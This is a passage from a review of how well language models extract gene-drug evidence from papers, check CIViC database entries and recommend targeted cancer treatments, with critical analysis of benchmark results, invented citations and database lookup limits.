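Another early test shows that scores fall as the question becomes more exact. *Enhancing biomedical relation extraction with directionality* (Lai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used an enlarged version of the BioRED dataset, with 1,000 abstracts. The names were already marked, and the software had to decide which pairs were related and how. The researchers added 10,864 labels showing which member of a pair acts on the other. These labels distinguish a drug that lowers a gene's activity from a gene whose protein breaks down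 the drug, but they don't distinguish sensitivity to a drug from resistance to it. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| System | Related pair | Pair and type of relation | Pair, type and whether the finding is new | Pair, type and which acts on which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 42.9 | 20.9 | 15.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Best system, a small trained model | 75.3 | 56.1 | 42.7 | 48.6 |

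Chemical-gene pairs were among the hardest to extract. Their score dropped by 11% when the researchers also scored which member of the pair acts on the other, and only gene-gene pairs dropped more (15%). For a knowledge base, it matters just as much whether a finding is new. Articles repeat earlier discoveries in their introductions, so a system that cannot tell a new finding from background will credit the result to the wrong paper.

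GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and current models would probably score much higher. BioRED's labels "positive correlation" and "association" are also vaguer than the categories in an oncology database, so some errors are disagreements about labels.

### Finding links in whole papers

A model that reads only abstracts will miss links. In *BioTriplex*, a collection of full papers with labelled gene-disease relations, the Discussion sections contain the most text describing these relations, and abstracts summarise those sections in a line or two. Abstracts of drug trials also often omit harmful effects. But Discussion sections describe other researchers' experiments too, so they are where a model can most easily credit a result to the wrong paper.

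*OncoCITE* (2026) has the most useful test of extraction from full cancer papers because it counts missed items and made-up items separately. The system, built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turns each page into an image so that it can read tables and figures as well as text. One agent plans the extraction, a second writes the evidence items and attaches word-for-word quotations, and a third compares each item with the paper and returns errors for correction, up to three times. A last step looks up standard identifiers for the genes, drugs and diseases.

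The developers ran the system on the ten papers about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, for which CIViC held evidence items. They then checked both CIViC's items and the system's against the papers. A critical error meant a wrong gene, a wrong variant position, a reversed effect or made-up data.

| What the developers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid CIViC items that the system also found | 21 of 25 (84%) |
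| Additional items from the system that the paper supported | 44 of 45 (98%) |
| Items from the system with a critical error | 0 of 69 |
| CIViC items that did not match the paper | 8 of 33 (24%) |

The system omitted four curated items and added one unsupported item. It made no critical errors in 69 items, but the true critical error rate could still be as high as 5.2%. The system was also tested on five newer papers that CIViC had not covered, some of which report mutations that stop the antibody drug talquetamab from working. It extracted another 39 items from these papers without a critical error, which lowers the upper limit to 3.4% for all 108 items.

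These results are encouraging, but the omission rate is uncertain. The paper-by-paper results show that the system recovered 24 of the 25 valid items, or 96% instead of 84%, and the supplement does not explain the difference. The 25 items also leave out much of what the papers contain. CIViC holds a median of one item per source, and the system found 44 valid items that the curators had not entered. Neither the curators nor the developers counted all the links in the papers, so a link that both the curators and the system missed is not counted as an omission.

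The matching rules were also lenient. An item could count as recovered if the gene, the disease and the "supports" or "does not support" field agreed, even if the drug did not. "Codon 12 mutation" could match G12A, G12C, G12D or G12S. That was reasonable for a 2005 myeloma study, because researchers often reported only the codon. But it would lose a crucial detail for the colon cancer patient from the first section, since sotorasib works against G12C and not against G12D.

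CIViC's curators misread two papers that the system extracted correctly, which shows how easily a curator can make such errors. Four items record that KRAS mutations at codon 12 make myeloma resistant to melphalan, a chemotherapy drug. The paper they cite tested dexamethasone and doxorubicin, and mentions melphalan only in its introduction, when describing another group's earlier study. Four more items record melphalan resistance from a paper that tested no drugs. It compared how often RAS mutations occur in myeloma (31%) and in a milder condition that can precede it (5%).

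All eight errors came from two of the ten papers, so 24% is at best a rough estimate of the error rate in CIViC as a whole. A curator who misunderstands one paper can produce several wrong items.

### Matching names to genes and variants

Before a database can store a gene-drug link, someone has to identify the exact gene or variant the paper means. Papers use old names, abbreviations and several numbering systems for the same variant.

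*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) tested this step on inherited variants, each paired with a paper by human experts. The researchers started with 529 pairs and dropped 63 (12%) because software could not convert the variant's name to a standard form or the identifiers conflicted. On the other 466, GPT-4o mini and a second small model matched most variants to the text by their exact identifiers. The dropped pairs were probably among the hardest to match, so the result is little evidence of how well the models handle awkwardly named variants.

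The proportion of unresolved names can be much higher. *GeneReL*, a platform that uses language models to extract regulatory links between genes, could assign standard names in 50.7% of its links and sent the rest to people for review. Of the links that the developers could compare with IntAct, a curated database, 86% were missing from it. Some of these may be real links that the curators had not yet added, and others may be mistakes. The developers warn that a link's absence from IntAct does not show that the link is correct.

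*Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compared seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, on 406 full papers. It tested links between genes and congenital heart defects, and no test of this size yet covers drugs.

### Choosing the relation for a given pair

Dil, Arodz and McInnes (2026), in *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, studied whether labelled examples help a model choose the right relation. The model got a title and abstract, two marked names and a fixed list of relations. Before each question, software searched a pool of labelled examples for those closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.

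Their main collection, GutBrainIE, contains abstracts on gut bacteria and mental health, with 15 relations such as "located in" and "change expression". The researchers scored the answers with *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores of the individual relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. Qwen3 14B, an open model from 2025, scored 0.105 without examples, 0.767 with ten and 0.877 with 25. Adding more examples changed the score by no more than the variation between repeated runs.

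Without examples, the model gave 39 answers outside the permitted list. It gave one or none with 20 to 35 examples and 16 with 60. These invalid answers were a minor problem throughout, since even 39 is about 0.2% of the 20,227 pairs in the test. Without examples, the model nearly always chose a permitted relation, but usually the wrong one.

A program could also get most GutBrainIE answers right without reading the abstracts. The rules restrict which relations are allowed between different types of entities, and 42 of the 45 combinations of types permit only one relation, so the program could look up the answer from the two types. The retrieved examples probably taught the model some of which relation goes with which types, and Dil and colleagues acknowledge that the rules strongly favour a program that uses this lookup.

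The researchers repeated the test on four other collections. ChemProt, the closest to gene-drug links, covers relations between chemicals and proteins, such as "antagonist". BC8 is a later release of BioRED, and DDI-2013 covers interactions between two drugs. The table gives the macro F1 of Qwen3 14B in non-reasoning mode and of a small model the researchers trained on each collection.

| Collection | Qwen3, no examples | Qwen3, 25 examples | Small trained model |
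|---|---|---|---|
| GutBrainIE | 0.105 | 0.877 | 0.440 |
| ChemProt | 0.450 | 0.591 | 0.565 |
| BioRED | 0.349 | 0.407 | 0.310 |
| BC8 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 0.265 |
| DDI-2013 | 0.351 | 0.548 | 0.842 |

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 scored 0.735 on ChemProt, much higher than the trained model. The trained model had a higher micro F1, which pools all the answers, on BioRED and BC8, because more than half of the pairs in them are labeled "association" and it had learned to favor that label. On DDI-2013, the trained model scored much higher on both measures.

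Dil and colleagues attribute the difference to what the labels mean. "Antagonist" describes a pharmacological fact that appears often in a language model's training data. DDI-2013's labels describe how a sentence discusses an interaction, such as whether it gives advice or explains a mechanism, and the writers of the annotation guideline chose the boundaries between labels. A couple of dozen examples seem too few to convey those boundaries. The researchers could rule out two other explanations, because DDI-2013 has a fairly even mix of labels and, like ChemProt, keeps each relation within one sentence.

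If they are right, "sensitive" or "resistant" should be easier for a model to extract than an evidence level. Whether a drug shrank tumours is a fact, but the line between CIViC's Level B and Level C is a rule about the number of patients. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026) reports a result from genetics that is consistent with this. When models graded the strength of the association between an inherited DNA difference and a trait, the best, a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Pro, reached a precision and recall of only about 0.61.

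### Does a drug target this gene?

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Drug–Gene Relationships in Cancer Using Literature-Augmented Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o in October 2024 to classify whether a given drug directly targets a given gene. Their software retrieved sentences about the drug, gene and cancer from the biomedical literature and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o labeled the drug as targeting the gene or not targeting it, or the evidence as undetermined, with high, medium or low confidence, and the researchers converted this to a score from 1 to 9.

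The test set contained 539 drug-gene pairs, of which 218 were real targets and 321 were not. The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. GPT-4o reached 0.88 without retrieval, 0.91 with ten abstracts and 0.94 with 40 sentences. But Mistral 7B, a small open model, did best without retrieval, at 0.91.

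Retrieval helped most clearly where scientific opinion had changed. Researchers first described the experimental drug CX-5461 as blocking RNA polymerase I, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. In 2021 another group showed that its main target is the protein TOP2B, which raises a safety concern. Without retrieval, GPT-4o said that CX-5461 does not target TOP2B. Given sentences from both the older and newer papers, it answered correctly with high confidence. It made a similar mistake with OTS964, naming TOPK, the target first proposed for the drug, and corrected this to CDK11 after retrieval. The researchers selected these two cases as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often retrieval corrects such errors.

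The 0.94 probably overstates how well the method would separate real targets from plausible false ones, because the wording of a question could by itself help a model guess the answer. The real targets came from a list of approved cancer drugs, and each question about them named a specific cancer. The false pairs came from PharmGKB, a database of how genes affect responses to drugs, which had no cancer type for them, so those questions said only "cancer".

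The false pairs come from PharmGKB's label "not associated", which means that a study found no significant link between the gene and the drug's effects. The researchers used it as evidence that the drug does not target the gene, which is a separate question. The targets of approved drugs are well known, and GPT-4o could often recognise them without reading anything, as the 0.88 shows. A harder test would pair each drug with close relatives of its real target, such as an EGFR drug with a related receptor that it does not block. Lai, Wang and colleagues write that the false pairs may favour well-studied drugs and genes. They also chose the best number of sentences to retrieve, between one and 100, by testing on the same 539 pairs, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

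A model with a high AUC can also report many false links when true links are rare, the same problem described earlier for rare markers. The team then screened all 30,816 pairs of 214 cancer genes and 144 approved cancer drugs, this time including indirect effects. The model reported 854 links with high confidence. If it wrongly linked only 1% of the unrelated pairs, about 300 of the 854 would be false.

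One of those links was between CTNNB1 mutations and the drug sorafenib in liver cancer. In clinical trial data, the 19 patients with the mutation went longer without progression on sorafenib than the 26 without it, but they did not live significantly longer. Mutated cell lines were more sensitive to the drug in laboratory tests, but there were only two of them. This evidence is suggestive but far weaker than a tumour board would need. The screen still rated the link "high confidence", the same as well-established ones.

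The researchers checked that confidence by gradually replacing the 40 retrieved sentences with irrelevant ones. When all were irrelevant, the model correctly answered "undetermined" with low confidence. A single relevant sentence usually changed its answer to "target". That is useful for a drug with little published research, but it also suggests that one mistaken sentence could produce a wrong answer.

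### Sorting guideline advice

Classifying is easiest when the source already states its advice. *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, on 385 summaries of guidelines on how a patient's inherited genes should affect drug treatment. Each model sorted the summaries into "no action needed", "consider dosage modification", "change medication", "monitor adverse effects" or "other". Five pharmacists sorted the same summaries and resolved their disagreements in a meeting.

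GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on 360 of the 385 summaries (93.5%) and Gemini on 357 (92.7%). The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. GPT-4o gave its most common answer 97.8% of the time and Gemini 98.9%, so asking one model the same question again would reveal few of its mistakes.

Comparing the two models' answers worked much better. They gave the same answer for 341 summaries, and only one of those answers was wrong. The 44 disagreements therefore contained 24 of GPT-4o's 25 errors. In 19 of the 44, the guideline recommended different actions for different genetic types, so no single category could be right for every patient. The one error the models shared, on the antidepressant trimipramine, had the same cause. The guideline recommends switching drugs for some patients and reducing the dose for others, and both models chose the dose reduction.

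Only 37 of the summaries (9.6%) concerned cancer or immune drugs, and most of the genes were for liver enzymes that break down medicines. The study therefore shows that models can sort clear advice into a few categories, but it provides little evidence about whether they can read a trial of a new drug against a tumour mutation. The researchers accepted any answer that made up at least 60% of the two models' 40 replies. For daunorubicin, a leukaemia drug, the accepted answer was wrongly to consider changing the dose, when the guideline recommended a genetic test.

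### Checking a stated claim

The most thorough test of how well models check claims against papers is CIViC-Fact, a dataset that Reisle and colleagues built from CIViC's own entries. Curators went back to 554 publications and marked the sentences that support or contradict 1,119 claims. Each claim states a gene and variant, a disease, a drug and the drug's effect. Given a claim and sentences from the paper, a model must decide whether the sentences support the claim, refute it, or don't give enough information.

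Correct entries alone would make a poor test, because a model could score well by always answering "supports". The researchers therefore made false claims that resemble the mistakes curators make:

- They replaced the stated effect with its opposite, so that the sentences now refute the claim.
- They replaced the disease with a broader or narrower term, which leaves the sentences insufficient.
- They combined variants, diseases and drugs from the same paper at random and paired the result with similar-sounding passages.
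- They used curators' written summaries as the evidence, and marked a summary as insufficient if it left out part of the claim.

The test set has 2,055 claims, split almost evenly among the three answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 34%. The researchers kept all claims from one paper in the same part of the data, so no model saw a test paper during training.

| Model (2024 or 2025) | Set-up | Accuracy |
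|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on CIViC-Fact | 89% |
| Best BERT-type classifier | Fine-tuned on CIViC-Fact | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | No examples | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | No examples | 72% |
| Best open model without training | No examples | 49% |

The small trained models did better than the much larger commercial ones, as on DDI-2013, and probably for a similar reason. The annotators had to define what counted as "not enough information". In 88% of the cases where experts disagreed, at least one had chosen that label, for example because a detail was implied but not stated. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples teaches a model how this team applies that label.

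Training may also teach the model how the team made its false claims. The team altered or generated more than half of the test claims, using the same methods as in the training data. The experts agreed with one another on 77.9% of claims, so a model that matches the official answer 89% of the time may partly have learned to recognize those methods. The commercial models were at a disadvantage because Reisle and colleagues told all models to give the label first and limited replies to 100 tokens, which left little room to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

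In practice, no curator marks the relevant sentences in advance, so the checking model got the five passages that a retrieval model ranked highest. A manual review found the needed evidence in those passages in 70 of 75 cases. Using them, the fine-tuned Llama model reached up to 85% on claims that a paper clearly supports or refutes, compared with 59% for the larger and commercial models.

### Errors by human curators

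Reisle and colleagues then ran the fine-tuned model on 1,431 real CIViC entries, including some that editors had not yet accepted or had already rejected. The model checked each entry three times, and the software flagged the entry if any answer differed from the CIViC record. The researchers reviewed 90 randomly chosen entries to see how well this worked.

| Entries in the random sample | Number | Needed correction |
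|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 (28.6%) |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 (3.9%) |
| All | 90 | 7 (7.8%) |

The 14 flagged entries, 15.6% of the sample, contained four of the seven errors. The published figure of 57.2% of all errors is based on only those seven, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 84%. The error rate of 7.8% is also uncertain and could be between about 4% and 15%. Even so, flagged entries were about seven times as likely to be wrong as the others, so an editor with limited time would do well to check them first.

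The researchers also went through all 278 flagged entries and could assess 245 of them. Of these, 91 (37%) needed action or had already received it, so almost two in three flags were false alarms. Leaving out 25 entries that editors had already rejected, 66 remained, most of them with one of three common errors:

- 29 had the wrong level of detail, such as "breast cancer" instead of "breast ductal carcinoma".
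- 17 should have recorded a combination of variants, which CIViC has only allowed since January 2023.
- 16 were plain human mistakes, such as colorectal cancer instead of melanoma, or a drug that the paper had not tested.

Most errors in the first group would not change anyone's treatment, but a missing combination could. The ponatinib entry described earlier appears to have lost a second mutation, which makes an effective drug look useless. The plain mistakes are the most dangerous. The untested drug is the same kind of error as the melphalan entries that *OncoCITE* found. Curators' errors also distort tests that use CIViC as the reference standard, as wrong chart labels did in the Mayo Clinic study.

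### Can a curator trust the explanation?

A flag is more useful if the model also explains it. Experts reviewed explanations from four models and rated GPT-4.1's the best. They judged 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations helpful with at most minor problems, compared with 39% to 45% for the two Llama models. But 14% of GPT-4.1's explanations contained a major error, meaning that they contradicted the source or themselves or drew an illogical conclusion. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen. The claim mentioned ibuprofen, but the study had not tested it.

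Some explanations were impressive. One claim named the variant S80N, but the paper called it S80I in one place. Gemini 2.5 translated the paper's DNA sequence into the amino acid it codes for and correctly concluded that S80I was a misprint.

Fine-tuning improved the small Llama model's labels much more than its explanations. A curator using the most accurate checker would therefore often get a correct flag with a poor explanation, and would have to read the passage to find out what was wrong with the entry. This need for human reading is consistent with CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies*, which allow language models to assist with curation and review but keep CIViC a human-curated database.

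## How often do models match the wrong drug to a mutation?

A model checking a CIViC entry can find the answer in the paper, but a model recommending treatment is given only a cancer type and a list of mutations, and must name a drug or grade the evidence for one. Unless it can look things up, it relies on its training. Most published tests of this task used models from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

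### Long lists of weak options

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology* (Benary, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared four early models with a physician from the molecular tumour board at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The study used ten fictional patients whose tumours had 59 genetic changes in total, most of them outside current guidelines. Each model had to list targeted drugs for each patient, and the researchers scored the lists against the physician's.

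| Source | Changes with at least one suggested drug | Median options per patient | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 21 of 59 | 4 | Reference standard |
| BioMedLM | 54 | 13 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 38 | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 37 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| Galactica | 24 | 3 | 0.19 |

The shorter lists scored better, but length was not the only problem. Galactica suggested about as many drugs as the physician, but most differed from the physician's choices.

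These scores are measured against one physician's list as the right answer, although specialists often disagree about genetic changes that the guidelines don't cover. Benary and colleagues note that the models scored close to established knowledge bases evaluated the same way. So the F1 is low partly because specialists disagree about which drugs belong on the list.

Members of the tumour board then compared the lists without knowing who had written them. In 37 of 43 answers they preferred the physician's list, often because the models' references were poor. Even so, they found at least one model suggestion helpful for every patient, and two useful options came only from the models. One was to block male hormones in a patient with salivary duct carcinoma and mutations in both HRAS and PIK3CA. Tumours with both mutations usually have the androgen receptor, through which male hormones act.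 The physician had not suggested this because the case included no test for the receptor, and in a real clinic the suggestion would mainly have been a reason to order one.

When Benary and colleagues repeated the questions with GPT-4, its F1 score was 0.26. Only 26 of its 74 options matched those from the older ChatGPT, so a hospital that had checked the older version would have known little about what the newer one would recommend.

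Early models also listed too many treatments in other tests. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a comparison in which every GPT-3.5 answer contained a treatment that agreed with American guidelines, but 34.3% also contained one that did not. In *Accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses*, 46% of ChatGPT-4.0's answers on 362 breast cancer patients fully matched the advice of an expert panel, and the model did worse when a case involved molecular markers. *Chatbot assistance in precision oncology treatment decision-making* (Burnette, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) reports mostly accurate advice across 50 scenarios, but the chatbots occasionally left out key treatments, and they recommended treatments without supporting data when a tumour had several mutations.

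### ChatGPT against a real tumour board

Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, gave the model 20 consecutive real patient cases, three times each. The molecular tumour board in Augsburg, Germany, had discussed these cases in the summer of 2021, just before ChatGPT-4.0's training data ended.

ChatGPT suggested a median of three treatments per patient, compared with one from the board. Some of ChatGPT's suggestions were based on the weakest evidence, levels 3 and 4 on a German scale that starts at 1A, while none of the board's were. These treatments made up an average of 15% of ChatGPT's suggestions per case according to one reviewer and 6% according to the other, and at least half of the cases had none. The highest shares were in three patients with many genetic changes and few standard drugs: one with a cancer of unknown origin,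 one with oesophageal cancer and one with a glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

The researchers published one answer in full. The patient had stage III rectal cancer, had received chemotherapy, and had nine genetic changes in the tumour. ChatGPT matched drugs to three of them, one gene at a time:

| Genetic change | Suggested drug | What the cited paper is about |
|---|---|---|
| EGFR E758K | Cetuximab or panitumumab | An EGFR mutation that makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab |
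| ALK F1193L | Crizotinib | Drug resistance in tumours driven by ALK |
| JAK1 T688P | Ruxolitinib | Blood cancers |

All three papers are real, but none supports the drug for this patient. ChatGPT also overlooked the most informative change on the list, POLE P286R. This mutation damages the enzyme that proofreads newly copied DNA, so the tumour collects a great many mutations, most of which do not drive its growth. The EGFR, ALK and JAK1 changes probably did not drive it either. Tumours with this POLE mutation often respond to immunotherapy, but ChatGPT only proposed further tests that might support using it.

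ChatGPT's three answers agreed more closely for this patient than for any other, yet Schmutz and colleagues list the case as the model's weakest. So getting the same drug three times is poor evidence that the drug is right. Across all 20 cases, repeated answers agreed moderately, with a median kappa of 0.51 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

The study's main quality score can hide such answers. It divides the number of correct recommendations by the number of all recommendations plus one. An answer with two correct recommendations and no wrong ones scores 2/3, as does an answer with six correct and two wrong. A harmful recommendation lowers the score no more than an irrelevant one. ChatGPT and the board scored about the same. The researchers also helped ChatGPT by pointing out any important fact it had misread or left out and asking again.

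The team reran four of the cases on later versions. GPT-4o scored lower than ChatGPT-4.0 in August 2024, averaging 0.50, but higher in August 2025, averaging 0.88. Deep Research, a mode that searches the web at length before answering, averaged 0.80, and none of the treatments it suggested rested on the weakest evidence. Four cases are too few to rank the versions.

### Grading variants from memory

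A tumour's gene report often lists many variants, most with no known bearing on treatment, so someone has to pick out the ones that matter before anyone looks for a drug. Lin, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*, tested three models from 2024 on this step, using 10,506 variants from the gene reports of 612 patients at a hospital in Taipei. The laboratory had listed about half of the variants as clinically relevant and the rest as having unknown significance. For variants in the OncoKB or CIViC databases, the researchers also asked the models what level the database gave them.

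| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or unknown | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| OncoKB level | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CIViC level | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Guessing would score about 0.50 in the first row, so Llama did no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73, recognising 94.1% of the unknown variants but only about 52% of the relevant ones. If a hospital used it to filter gene reports, it would discard almost half of the relevant variants before anyone looked for a drug. Some of these misses would not affect treatment, because laboratories also list harmful mutations for which no drug exists.

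In the over-grading mentioned earlier, the models put some CIViC Level B variants at Level A and some Level C variants at A or B. In the OncoKB test, most mistakes were only one level off, but the models often gave a sensitivity level to variants from the resistance levels, R1 and R2.

The very low CIViC scores are probably also due to CIViC grading each publication separately. One variant can therefore have entries at several levels, and a model given only the variant can't determine which one the reference standard uses. Qwen's score rose from 0.25 to 0.70 when the researchers accepted any of its first three answers.

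Lin and colleagues examined the models' explanations for some of the errors:

- KRAS G12C in lung cancer belonged at OncoKB Level 1 because the FDA had approved a drug for it. Llama and Qwen gave it Level 3A, apparently because they did not know of the approval.
- NTRK1 Q570* cuts the protein short, and no evidence shows that it activates the gene. Fusions of NTRK1 do activate it, and drugs called TRK inhibitors work against them. Llama treated the variant as activating and gave it CIViC Level A, and GPT-4o gave it Level B.
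- MSH6 K1358fs*2 removes only the last two amino acids of a DNA repair protein, is fairly common in healthy people and is probably harmless. All three models assumed that it disables DNA repair and gave it Level B.

The second mistake could lead a doctor to prescribe a TRK inhibitor to someone whose tumour has no target for it. The third could do the same with immunotherapy, which works well in tumours that have lost this kind of DNA repair.

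Comparing models was a better check than repeating the question, as it was for the guideline summaries that Hsu and colleagues tested. Over 100 runs, each model gave the same answer to most questions about the patients' variants more than 90% of the time. All three models agreed on 26.3% of the variants, and 97.3% of those shared answers were right. A person would still have to check nearly three quarters of the variants, and the MSH6 variant shows that models can also agree on a wrong answer.

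A longer, more specific prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on the patients' variants from 0.57 to 0.72 but led to a different kind of error. Qwen then marked nearly half of the relevant variants as unknown, much as GPT-4o had done. The longer prompt also lowered Qwen's scores for OncoKB and CIViC levels.

### What a lookup adds

A model with access to a drug database does not have to rely on its training to identify which drugs regulators have approved. *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* describes how a team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston connected GPT-4o to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, which lists the cancer types and genetic changes each targeted drug is approved for. Software finds the Almanac entries that best fit an oncologist's question and adds them to the prompt, and GPT-4o uses them to write its answer.

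Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent*, gave GPT-4 more freedom by letting it choose which tools to use. Their agent can search OncoKB, PubMed and Google, measure tumours on scans, and call image models that predict KRAS and BRAF mutations from microscope slides. The table compares these two systems with the CIViC connection that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built and with Lin and colleagues' test of retrieval from CIViC and a list of FDA approvals.

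| Test | Model | Alone | With lookup | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 86–89% | Up to 95% | Correct approved drugs, researchers' questions |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | GPT-5 | 30% | 95% | Match with CIViC's own entries |
| Ferber and colleagues | GPT-4 | 30% | 87% | Share of expected items the answer contained |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 57% | 66% | Relevant or unknown variant |

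Lookup helped in every test, but the four percentages in each column measure different things. Approved drugs appear in guidelines, news reports and textbooks, so GPT-4o could already name most of them. GPT-5's 30% comes from questions about individual CIViC entries, such as what the database holds on AREG expression, panitumumab and colorectal cancer. Without lookup, it usually answered "No Evidence" even where evidence existed, and it missed 65 of 108 supported effects. This shows that it had memorised little of CIViC, but it does not mean that 70% of its treatment advice would be wrong.

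When GPT-5 browsed the CIViC website as a person would, it scored 83%, but took about seven minutes per question instead of 43 seconds.

The Almanac results changed considerably between versions of the study. In the 2025 preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, the model alone got 54–69% of its recommendations right. The lookup raised this to 73–85% with free-text entries and to 91–99% with entries structured into fields. In the published version the model alone scored 86–89%, so the benefit of the lookup shrank from at least 30 percentage points to fewer than ten. A change this large probably comes from the questions, prompts or scoring, and it makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

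Precision in the preprint was 49.0% with free text and 79.9% with structured entries. Even in the better set-up, about one in five drugs the model named was not among the expected answers.

For a more realistic test, the team collected about 100 questions from oncologists at Dana-Farber and other Boston-area hospitals, and the published system answered 93% of them correctly. Dougherty reports in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant* that the model sometimes invented a drug when the search found no approved one for a patient. After Jun lowered the setting that controls how much the model's output varies, the model reported that no approved option existed. The team offers the system for research only.

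Ferber and colleagues tested their agent on 20 simulated patients. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* gives the counts from this test. Experts listed 109 items that good answers should contain, of which GPT-4 alone supplied 33 and the agent supplied 95. This comparison measures omissions, although the study's abstract calls it decision-making accuracy. The experts also judged 223 of the agent's 245 statements correct, so about one statement per patient was wrong. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the test shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness.

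### Real and invented citations

A doctor who doubts a recommendation will want to look up its source. In the 2023 test, Benary and colleagues checked whether the clinical trial numbers the models gave were real.

| Model | Trial numbers | Did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 85 | 27 (32%) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 17 | 1 (6%) |
| Perplexity, which searches the web | 34 | 0 |

With only 34 numbers, Perplexity's true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

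Retrieval does not always prevent invented references. Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, connected Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, to PubMed and asked it to recommend treatments, with citations, for patients from the tumour board in Tübingen, Germany. For each patient, software searched PubMed for the diagnosis and one mutated gene, such as "Occult metastatic melanoma NRAS", and passed the articles to the model. The researchers then searched for every reference the model cited.

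| Result of the search | Share of references |
|---|---|
| Exact article on PubMed | 76.0% |
| Invented, no such article anywhere | 17.1% |
| Real article with a slightly wrong title | 3.4% |
| Real article outside PubMed | 3.4% |

The model was supposed to work from the articles it received, so the invented references suggest that it was also drawing on its training.

Board members judged 87% of the real references irrelevant to the patient. This fell to 68% when a doctor rather than the software wrote the questions. In one answer, the model cited a 1999 study of the structure of a protein called RhoA for insight into resistance to drugs that target HER2. The study is about how RhoA binds another protein, but a program that checks only whether references exist would accept it.

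Board members judged 53% of the treatment suggestions "off-base" with automatic questions and 37.5% with the doctor's questions. These percentages fit a sample of 19 answers in the first group and perhaps only eight in the second, so the improvement may be due to chance.

Ferber and colleagues' agent, which used a much stronger model with better tools, still cited the relevant guidelines accurately only 75.5% of the time, so a doctor who followed its citations would often not find the claim in the source.

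### What retrieval cannot repair

Looking up a mutation helps only if the database links it to a drug, and for most mutations it does not. The Charité physician found a treatment for only 21 of the 59 genetic changes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues drew all 100 of their test questions from existing CIViC entries, so their 95% result does not show what the model does when the database has nothing on a tumour. The invented drugs in the Almanac test suggest that a model may make up a treatment in such cases.

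Databases also leave out treatments that doctors use. In a precision oncology trial, according to Dana-Farber, the Almanac's matching software identified the treatment strategy that patients received in 47% of cases. A language model that read the Almanac perfectly would have the same limit. It could suggest other treatments from memory, but the doctor couldn't be sure that a curator had checked them.

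Entries also go out of date. The Almanac's curators update it monthly or quarterly. OncoKB added 25 treatments in 2025, and at that rate a database updated quarterly could be about six treatments behind just before each update. Evidence for a drug can also stay in a database after the drug leaves the market, as tazemetostat did. Approvals differ between countries, so the Almanac system lets the user choose a region.

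Even a complete and current database can return the wrong entry. The CIViC server matches a user's words to the closest name on its lists by counting the pairs of neighbouring characters that two names share. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" each contain eight pairs, counting the space, and have seven in common:

2 × 7 / (8 + 8) = 0.875

The same variant in its long form, "KRAS Gly12Cys", has twelve pairs and shares seven with "KRAS G12C":

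2 × 7 / (12 + 8) = 0.70

The wrong variant is therefore closer in spelling than the right one. The server's lists of alternative names prevent the mix-up if they include the long form. If they don't, or if CIViC has no entry for the variant, the server could return evidence about a similarly spelled variant, and the model would summarise it fluently. For the colon cancer patient with KRAS G12C, confusion with G12D would leave sotorasib out of the answer. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose spelling-based matching for its speed and acknowledge that more complex methods match names more accurately. A user who opens the links in the answer can see which variant the entries describe.

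The question put to a model can also lack a fact that decides the treatment. Berman and colleagues' software sent only the diagnosis and the gene to the model. One patient had cancer where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with extra copies of ERBB2, the gene for HER2. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan because the tumour stained strongly for HER2 and the patient had already received trastuzumab. The model had neither fact, and more articles from PubMed would not have supplied them.

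### Newer models

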